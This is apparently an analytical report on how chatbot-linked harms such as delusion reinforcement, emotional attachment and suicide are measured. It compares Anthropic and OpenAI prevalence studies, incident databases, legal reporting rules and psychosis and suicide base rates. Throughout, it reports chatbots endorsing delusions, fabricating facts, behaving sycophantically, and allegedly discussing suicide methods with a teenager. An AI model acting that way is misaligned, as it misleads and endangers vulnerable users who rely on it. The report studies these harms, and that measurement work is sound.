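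The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for the three types of disempowerment potential and for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude.

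Opus rated 0.076% of all the conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe reality distortion potential. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the severe rate as 1 in 1,300, the moderate rate as about 1 in 245 and the mild rate as about 1 in 60. Counting moderate conversations too would raise the figure to about 0.5%, and adding mild ones would raise it to about 2%, 28 times the severe rate.

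For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened ("actualised" distortion). It found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of the full sample, or about 720 conversations. Some of these users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Others appeared to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of what they now believed.

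About 7,200 conversations were rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, and 720 of them, roughly one in ten, showed signs of actual distortion. Some of the 720 may have been rated only moderate, so dividing the rate of actual distortion (0.048%) by the rate of severe ratings (0.076%) does not show that 63% of severe conversations led to actual distortion.

Sharma and colleagues think 0.048% is probably too low, because someone who acts on a false belief may never come back and tell Claude. That is plausible, but Opus could also have wrongly marked conversations as actualised, and the team checked this step on only a handful of positive examples. If Opus had made that mistake in one in ten of the 7,200 conversations, those errors would account for all 720 counted as actualised. The estimate is a minimum only if missed cases outnumber false positives.

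### Checking Claude's ratings

To test Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales (three types of potential and four amplifying factors), for a total of 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of the ratings and came within one level in 96%.

The 96% figure is weak support for a count of severe conversations, because it counts a rating as a success if it is within one level of the correct answer, even when a moderate conversation is rated severe. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would succeed on all but the severe ones, and would never identify a severe case.

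Suppose that 500 of the 7,200 conversations were truly severe and the other 6,700 were moderate. If Opus rated all the severe ones correctly but rated a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, it would count 1,170 severe conversations, more than twice the true number. Yet all its ratings would be within one level of the correct rating, and 91% would be exactly right.

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. The reported 1,140 severe conversations are about 1% of the 110,233 that Opus rated, so a false-alarm rate of about 1% would produce the whole figure. Even if Opus had raised no false alarms on 50 ordinary conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 6%.

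The first stage probably introduced less error. The team ran both models on 5,000 other conversations and found that Haiku had removed 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If Haiku missed severe reality distortion at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the figure only from 0.076% to about 0.086%. But the test measured only whether the two models agreed, and no human judged the missed conversations. It also used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and Haiku kept 22% of those, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic.

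Sharma and colleagues say their study doesn't provide "high-precision estimates". I would treat 0.076% as a rough indication that Claude seriously endorses delusions or invents facts in around one conversation in a thousand, and I wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were several times lower.

### From conversations to users

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so comparing them requires guessing how severe conversations are spread among users. Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations with Claude in a week. At Anthropic's rate, 760 of the million conversations would be severe. If each involved a different person, 0.76% of users would be affected. If they came only from people whose ten conversations were all severe, 76 people would be affected, or 0.076%.

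The rate among Claude users could therefore be about the same as OpenAI's or eleven times higher, even before we consider that the two companies were looking for different things. It could also be lower. If users still averaged ten conversations a week but the affected users had 50, all severe, only about 15 users would be affected, or 0.015%.

Some concentration of conversations among particular users seems likely, because Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought validation and then built on it. But the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell which ones came from the same person.

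A conversation is also an awkward unit because its length varies so much. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, the median conversation had 14 messages, but a few very long ones raised the average to about 82. Someone who discussed the same delusion in a new chat every morning for a week could count seven times, but would count only once if they kept a single chat going.

### The figures side by side

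The main company estimates and the Vanderbilt one differ in almost every respect:

| | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues: severe | Sharma and colleagues: actualised | Bergson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.07% | 0.076% | 0.048% | 0.013% |
| Unit | User | Conversation | Conversation | Patient |
| Period | One week | 12–19 December 2025 | 12–19 December 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
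| Denominator | ChatGPT users active that week | 1,499,397 Claude conversations | 1,499,397 Claude conversations | 215,712 patients in mental health care |
| Threshold | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | User appears to have adopted a distorted belief | Chatbot use worsened psychosis in a diagnosed patient |
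| Potential or actual harm | Possible illness, whatever the cause | Potential | Apparent actual effect, judged from the chat | Actual, judged from medical notes |
| Validation | Outside experts reviewed the definitions; no error rates in the announcement | One person rated 50 conversations | A handful of positive examples | Two raters agreed 86.1% of the time; not clinically validated |

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", and cite OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Two estimates converge if they measure the same thing and give similar results. The user rate is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate. The message rate is much closer, but a count of messages isn't comparable to a count of patients.

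We can test the claim by applying OpenAI's rate to Vanderbilt's patients. If only one in five of the 215,712 patients used ChatGPT in a given week, and they were no more likely than other users to show signs of psychosis or mania, about 30 of them would show signs in that week alone, whereas the Vanderbilt team found 28 cases in more than three years.

The two results don't contradict each other either. Many users with signs of psychosis never see a psychiatrist, and a psychiatrist who sees them may not ask about chatbots or may not think that ChatGPT made them worse. With so many possible reasons for a gap, the Vanderbilt figure could have been ten times higher or lower without casting doubt on OpenAI's. A better test would run OpenAI's detector on the chat histories of patients who agreed to share them, and compare the results with a psychiatrist's assessment of the same patients. Bergson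 and colleagues call for studies that include chat logs, though mainly to find out how chatbots affect psychosis.

### Attachment and suicide

The companies' categories overlap more for emotional attachment than for psychosis. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In the Claude study, "moderate" attachment means a strong emotional bond that substitutes for human relationships, and "severe" means that the user's identity has become bound up with the AI, as when someone writes "I don't know who I am without you".

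About 0.28% of Claude conversations had moderate or severe attachment, and about 0.08% had severe attachment. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users falls between them, so ChatGPT looks better or worse than Claude depending on which level we choose. OpenAI's definition seems closer to the moderate level, but the two companies' figures still use different units. Attached users may talk to a chatbot many times a day, in which case a share of conversations would overstate the share of people.

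Figures on suicide are even less comparable. The nearest category in the Claude study is severe vulnerability, found in about 1 in 300 conversations. It includes people in acute suicidal crisis, but also people facing domestic violence or several other crises at once. Most conversations rated moderate or severe for vulnerability had no explicit mention of self-harm.

Anthropic also runs a detector that shows users a banner with crisis resources when a conversation suggests suicidal thoughts or involves a fictional scenario about suicide or self-harm. Including fiction makes sense for a banner, since a novelist can ignore it and a person using fiction to describe their own feelings may need it. But a count of these banners would include both cases, so it couldn't be compared with OpenAI's count of explicit suicidal planning or intent.

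### Later figures and trends

Bergson and colleagues were still using OpenAI's estimate in October 2026, a year after OpenAI cautioned that the estimate might "change materially" as its methods and users changed.

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measures a different behavior, sycophancy, meaning that Claude agreed with or praised the user too readily. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Around 6% of these were requests for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was 25% for guidance on relationships and 38% for spirituality.

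The 9% is a share of guidance conversations only, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.076%. The sycophantic conversations it counts were about 0.5% of the filtered sample, and they include far milder problems than confirming a delusion, such as agreeing that someone should quit their job without a plan. Although both studies came from Anthropic and were only a few months apart, they can't show whether Claude had become more or less likely to endorse delusions.

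Filtering for unique users stops a few very active people from dominating the results, but the resulting figure still isn't the share of users affected. If the researchers kept one conversation per person, someone with one sycophantic conversation out of ten would have a one-in-ten chance of being counted.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend using a single set of criteria. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models released shortly before might explain this, but the rise was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed too. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, users have less reason to complain about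 them, so emotional conversations make up more of the feedback even if they are no more common overall. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude.

### What a fair comparison would need

Companies first need to use the same criteria before their figures can be compared. Sharma and colleagues published their full rating instructions so that other companies could use them. But two companies following the same instructions could still get different results if they used different models to do the rating. When the team tested two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet 4.5, on the same 50 conversations, they matched the human rater about equally often, but Sonnet was off by more than one level on 10% of the ratings and Opus on 4%.

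Companies therefore also need a shared set of transcripts that several trained people have labelled. Each company could run its detector on the set and publish how many true cases the detector missed and how many ordinary conversations it wrongly flagged. Chat logs like those that Moore and colleagues collected could supply true cases, if the participants agreed. The set would also need many conversations that only look delusional, such as fiction and roleplay.

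To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a company would have to test it on about 30,000 of them with no false alarms. The test conversations should also resemble the company's own traffic. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations, and had them first try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

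If OpenAI had clinicians review a random 1,000 of the users its detector flags in a week, it could estimate the share who really show signs of psychosis or mania to within about three percentage points. Multiplying that share by the 560,000 users flagged would estimate the number of true cases among them and indicate whether most of the flags are false alarms. The review wouldn't show how many cases the detector had missed, and the clinicians would still be judging from text alone.

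OpenAI already has people review some sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature in which people aim to review safety notifications in under an hour. The proportion they confirm would be useful evidence of that system's accuracy. Reviewing everything may be impossible. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would require far fewer staff.

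Finally, companies would have to report the same units over the same periods. The most useful figures would be the number of different users flagged in a week, a month and a year, and the total number of users in each period. Anthropic already publishes half-yearly reports on child sexual abuse material and on government requests for data, so regular reporting on sensitive subjects is feasible.

### Why companies are cautious

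Privacy is a serious reason not to publish more. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone they know, and a leaked transcript about a delusion or a suicide attempt could do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) considers the possibility that someone could use published data to work out that a particular person has a serious medical condition. Anthropic's outside researchers saw no conversations, only totals and summaries of groups of similar conversations, and Anthropic removed any group that was too small. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

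A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and Anthropic acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to catch when these protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations. Removing small groups can also hide cases of rare harms. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, roughly the number each outside group studied, a harm found in 0.076% of conversations would appear about 190 times. If the software split those conversations into several groups, some might be too small to publish.

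Anthropic also warns that its summaries of groups can "assume the worst", because its instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. If researchers ask what went wrong in every conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find fault in ordinary chats too. The company advises against using the size of these groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Sharma and colleagues used fixed categories, including "none", for their 0.076% figure. Their finding that distortion happened more often through flattery than through outright fabrication is less certain, because it relies on grouped summaries.

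Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations with AI. Researchers can use such a collection to test whether a set of criteria works, but they can't use it to estimate how common a harm is among all ChatGPT users unless its conversations are representative of theirs.

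A company could publish a detector's error rates and the number of different accounts it flags in a year without revealing anything about a particular user, so privacy doesn't explain withholding them. Companies may instead worry that a large number would attract headlines and perhaps lawsuits, or that a high error rate would be embarrassing.

OpenAI also advises caution because its taxonomies keep changing, so future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It should keep improving its definitions rather than freeze a poor one for the sake of a consistent series. But whenever it changes a definition, it could apply the old and new versions to the same week of conversations and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of any rise or fall came from the new definition.

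## What do AI incident databases count?

AI incident databases gather public reports of harm, mostly news articles, and sort them into entries. Outsiders can compile these databases without access to AI companies' chat logs. One entry may describe a single death, seven lawsuits or a statistic about hundreds of thousands of people, so the number of entries is not the number of victims.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on human editors, while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies on language models. In 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Both probably draw on much of the same news, so much of this sixfold gap must come from how they select news reports and group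 them into incidents. A third database, the AIAAIC repository ("AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, when the AIID held 759, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

### How news becomes an entry

Anyone can send the AIID a report, which is its term for a source such as an article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of the event behind the reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped to produce it, and that the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience. At least one source must support all three points.

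Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the seven most frequent submitters had supplied about 70% of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, counting all anonymous submitters as one. The most common source was *The Guardian*.

The OECD monitor is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then label each AI-related event, and each article about it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the monitor gives the event the articles' label. Another OpenAI model writes the title and summary, and checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar existing entries. OpenAI's models therefore classify lawsuits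 against OpenAI, though the entries below show no sign that this favours the company.

AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them, but its scope is wider. It has entries for smog from the gas turbines at a data centre and for a copyright lawsuit over training data. Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application produced the smog.

### Where the definitions differ

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the databases' definitions. Together with the databases' working rules, they differ on four points:

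| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged or established harm | An allegation is enough | The AI must have led to harm, but the monitor accepts allegations in practice | The event must be public; the definition doesn't ask for proof |
| Near misses | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazards, which the monitor counts separately | Incidents |
| Role of the AI | Without it, the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way | It led to the harm "directly or indirectly" | The event caused or could have caused harm and relates to AI |
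| When a new incident begins | When there is a new underlying event; later lawsuits join the old incident | Often when an article appears more than four days after the event | The definition doesn't say |

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide and a flatmate steps in. The AIID would count this as an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the death. If the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the message, the AIID usually wouldn't count it. The OECD's rules would classify the case with the flatmate as a hazard rather than an incident, unless the user had already suffered psychological harm.

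All these definitions fit a death better than a slow decline. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, and the AIID requires a specific event or a traceable episode. When someone gradually gives up their friends for a chatbot, there may be no event that an editor could assign a date to.

The AIID's test of the AI's role is also hard to apply to a suicide. An editor can't tell from a newspaper article whether the person would have died without the AI, so the entry has to rely on what the family or their lawyers allege.

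### One death, several entries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he misused ChatGPT and says the chatbot repeatedly encouraged him to seek help.

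The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one entry for his death, *Incident 1192* (2025). The editors dated the entry to the day he died and attached later articles about the lawsuit as further reports. They qualified nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly."

The OECD monitor has at least three entries for one teenager's suicide. The first, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), dates from August. When OpenAI replied in court, the monitor added OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). A campaign for new legislation led to OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026). His death may also be one of the two covered by OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025).

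The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. The similarity check is supposed to join related entries, but it evidently did not join these, so the same death appears in both 2025 and 2026.

An entry can also cover too many cases. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven lawsuits involving four suicides. Five days later, the monitor added OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), which also describes seven California lawsuits. If these are the same seven lawsuits, the monitor lists four deaths as two incidents.

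The monitor's summaries of the Raine case came to present an allegation as fact, although no court had ruled in the meantime. In August 2025, the model wrote that the parents were "alleging" what ChatGPT had done. By April 2026, it wrote that their son died "after ChatGPT provided information and encouragement related to self-harm".

Its labels for individual articles are inconsistent too. In the November entry, the model labelled most articles about OpenAI's court reply as incidents, but labelled two "complementary information", one because OpenAI disputed the cause and the other because it was mainly about OpenAI's defence. The entry also includes an unrelated story about holiday advertising.

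### One statistic as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single entry, *Incident 1253*, for OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance. The entry is dated to the day OpenAI published the estimates. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. An editor could still argue that the entry describes real harm, because one of the attached articles mentions users who were hospitalised or died.

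The AIID's current rules, dated 1 October 2026, would probably exclude OpenAI's statistic. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat aggregate claims as "issues", the database's category for potential or undetected harm, unless they can identify particular events. In November 2026, however, AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* still listed the statistic as one of four incidents that had harmed this group. The other three were individual deaths. Counting the statistic raises the number of people these entries represent from three to more than a million.

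The OECD monitor filed news about the same estimates under *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* (2025), although the estimates were not about minors. The monitor's model labelled some articles as incidents, on the grounds that ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, and labelled others, about OpenAI's safety improvements, as complementary information. Under the OECD's definitions, a statistic about possible signs of illness is at most evidence of a hazard.

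### What companies must report by law

Legal definitions are mostly narrower because they create duties for companies. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death and serious harm to a person's health, so near misses don't count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies must report a death within 10 days and serious harm to health within 15 days.

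These deadlines apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include an ordinary chatbot. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The definition doesn't mention mental health, so a company could dispute whether a psychotic episode without physical injury is serious harm. It could dismiss emotional dependence much more easily than a long hospital stay, which would be hard to dispute. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, so researchers may never be able to count them.

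California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These are deaths or injuries from tampering with, stealing or losing control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A suicide after months of ordinary conversation with a chatbot fits none of these categories, however strong the evidence that the chatbot contributed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

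California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This figure will count safety messages, so it will rise if an operator improves its detector and reaches more people in distress. An operator that ignores everyone in distress could report zero.

The two test cases come out very differently under these rules:

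| Rule | Lawsuit over one suicide | OpenAI's statistic |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | One incident | One incident in 2025; probably an issue under the 2026 rules |
| OECD monitor | At least three incidents | Part of an incident about minors |
| AIAAIC's definition | An incident | Doubtful, since a statistic is not a sudden event |
| EU "serious incident" | Reportable if it happened in the EU, the Act covered the system and the chatbot contributed to the death | Not reportable without particular cases of serious harm |
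| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| SB 243 | Included only if the chatbot referred the user to a crisis service | Not included, though referrals to these users would be |

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. In simplified form:

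Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose chatbot use triples, the risk per conversation halves, and journalists report twice the share of cases. The incident database's count triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each conversation has become safer.

A harm has to pass six steps before it enters a database. Someone must detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database's maintainers must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If half the cases reaching each step passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. Some harms are also more likely to get through than others. A teenager's death that leads to a lawsuit in the United States is likely to pass every step, whereas a lonely adult's dependence on a chatbot may go undetected.

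The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the harm becomes more common, if journalists turn to other topics.

### Asking a countable question

To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues first write a precise question in a format they call SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, the four parts are:

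- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year.

The unit of count is therefore a conversation, and the harm is potential, not actual.

The next step is to estimate the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement is best, followed by a combination of indirect sources and then expert judgement. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The directions of the two trends then determine one of four trajectories:

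| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue what works |

If the evidence can't show either trend clearly, the question is "unclassifiable".

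### The self-harm case study

Mengesha and colleagues first searched for matching database entries and used a language model to assess how many instances of harm each contained. In the AIID, they found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individuals. Three described safety tests in which researchers had drawn bad responses from chatbots, and three were composite stories that covered many people.

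The model estimated that the twelve entries contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all came from two of the composite stories, one about OpenAI's statistic and one about chatbot characters that promote harmful behaviour. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

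Because so few of these conversations reach a database, the researchers also built an estimate from other sources. They used ChatGPT's weekly users, the American share of them (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots to estimate that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. Adding up the months gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

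They based their estimate of harm on OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide. They put the share of undesirable responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying these shares by the exposure gives 2.4 million undesirable responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
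| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID entries about individuals | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Instances of harm assessed in AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| OECD cases without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
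| Estimated harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trajectory as Mitigating, with medium confidence. To allow for error, they ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%.

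The label "mitigating" is easy to misread, because the estimated number of bad responses rose by two thirds. The researchers say the label should always appear beside the underlying estimates.

The result also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so harm per exposure is that share, which fell because newer models did better on the tests. The test conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the share of bad responses in ordinary conversations was probably lower, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, which is doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable.

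Yearly totals also hide a large swing. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, the weekly figure would have peaked at around 150,000 in July, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

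Even so, the case study is a clear improvement on counting entries, because the assumptions behind its estimate are explicit and a critic can replace a doubtful one and recalculate. Someone who saw only that the OECD's matches went from eight to 77 might conclude that chatbots had become ten times as dangerous.

### The case for admitting almost everything

Broad admission rules make sense for a new harm, much as a loose case definition does at the start of an outbreak investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, and lists finding new risks and preventing repeats among the uses of incident reports. If a database recorded only cases whose facts a court had established, its first record of a dangerous product might come years late.

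Another advantage of the AIID is that anyone can read the articles behind an entry and disagree with the editors, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the conversations behind its 0.07% figure.

The warning may not be very early, though. The AIID added Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued, four and a half months after he died. A database that depends on the news can't include a harm until journalists report it, and families may not speak publicly until they have a lawyer.

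Broad rules also make the totals hard to use. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. The AIID's rules allow separate entries for a campaign and a single event within it, which helps people find both but counts the event twice.

Mengesha and colleagues defend the databases as a lower bound, because so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably undercounts them. This argument is reasonable for individual cases that someone has checked, but much weaker for a total of 110,025 that depends on a language model's reading of composite stories.

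A database could publish better counts without narrowing its broad admission rules. Editors could mark each entry as an individual case, a safety test or an aggregate claim, and record how many identified people it covers. For the AIID's twelve matches from 2025, they would then report six individual cases, three tests and three aggregate claims instead of a single total.

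## Must the chatbot have caused the harm?

Anyone defining chatbot-linked harm has to specify what "linked" means. The loosest option, a timing rule, counts any harm that began or got worse after the person used a chatbot. A participation rule also requires a record of what the chatbot contributed, such as a log showing that the chatbot endorsed a delusion. A causation rule counts only harm that would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the chatbot.

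Researchers have used all three criteria. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* selected its 35 sources by timing, although the order of events is listed as unclear in the paper's own table for one of them, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students. Augustin and colleagues require participation, meaning that the chatbot must have helped to build the delusion. Bergson and colleagues require causation, since a rater who decides that chatbot use worsened a patient's psychosis is also deciding that the patient would have been better off without the chatbot.

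A chatbot can cause harm without being the only cause. Suppose someone goes two nights without sleep while a chatbot encourages a strange belief, then becomes ill, and would have stayed well if either had been absent. The lost sleep and the chatbot both caused the illness, so a case definition that requires causation should count this person.

### How many cases would happen anyway?

People developed psychosis long before chatbots existed, and many of those who develop it now will have used one recently. We can estimate how many such coincidences to expect. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined 44 estimates and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. If that number held steady for a year and chatbots had no effect on anyone's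 mental health, the expected number of new cases among users would be:

1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 320,000 a year

That is about 6,100 people a week, and nearly all of them would satisfy a rule based on timing.

The same calculation works for suicide. The global rate was 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's statement *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, about 107,000 of OpenAI's users would die by suicide each year, or 290 a day, even if chatbots played no part. Finding ChatGPT on a dead person's phone is therefore not evidence that it contributed, though a log in which it discussed suicide methods with them may be.

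Both totals are rough. The psychosis rate comes from adults aged 18 to 64, and 79% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed were done in Europe, whereas OpenAI's users live all over the world and include teenagers. One study of six countries found 44.2 new cases per 100,000 people aged 18 to 24, and 5.5 per 100,000 aged 60 to 64. At the younger group's rate, we would expect 530,000 cases among all of OpenAI's users.

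Estimated rates vary even more with place and study method, from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States. Applied to all users, these rates would give 76,000 and 1.1 million cases. Some of that variation comes from how studies identified cases. Studies that used registers covering a whole health system found far higher rates of some psychotic disorders than studies that counted people arriving at a psychiatric service.

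The suicide rate is also an imperfect fit. It is age-standardised, meaning statisticians adjusted it to a standard mix of ages to compare countries, and chatbot users have a different mix. It is five years old too, though WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* lists no global estimates after 2021.

Chatbot users may also differ from other people of the same age and country. Lonely or sleepless people might use chatbots more, which would raise the expected number of cases, while people too ill to hold a conversation would use them less. These uncertainties could make the totals several times larger or smaller, but they can't bring the totals close to zero.

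The 320,000 covers only first episodes. Many more people already have a psychotic illness that gets better and worse over the years. Most definitions include worsening, so they would also count these people's relapses.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed among so many coincidental cases. If chatbots increased new cases by 10%, about 32,000 more people would become ill each year. But the uncertainty in the pooled rate alone gives an expected range of 264,000 to 380,000 cases, and the higher total would still be within it.

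Requiring participation removes most of the coincidences. Suppose a quarter of the 320,000 people told a chatbot about their delusions as they became ill, and it agreed with one in ten of them. Each year, 8,000 logs would then contain a chatbot endorsing the delusion of someone who was going to become ill anyway. Those replies would still be bad, and might have made some of these people worse, but they would not be evidence that chatbots had caused 8,000 illnesses.

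### How drug safety grades a single case

Drug regulators have the same problem, because people who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. Two methods of judging individual cases are widely used, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017).

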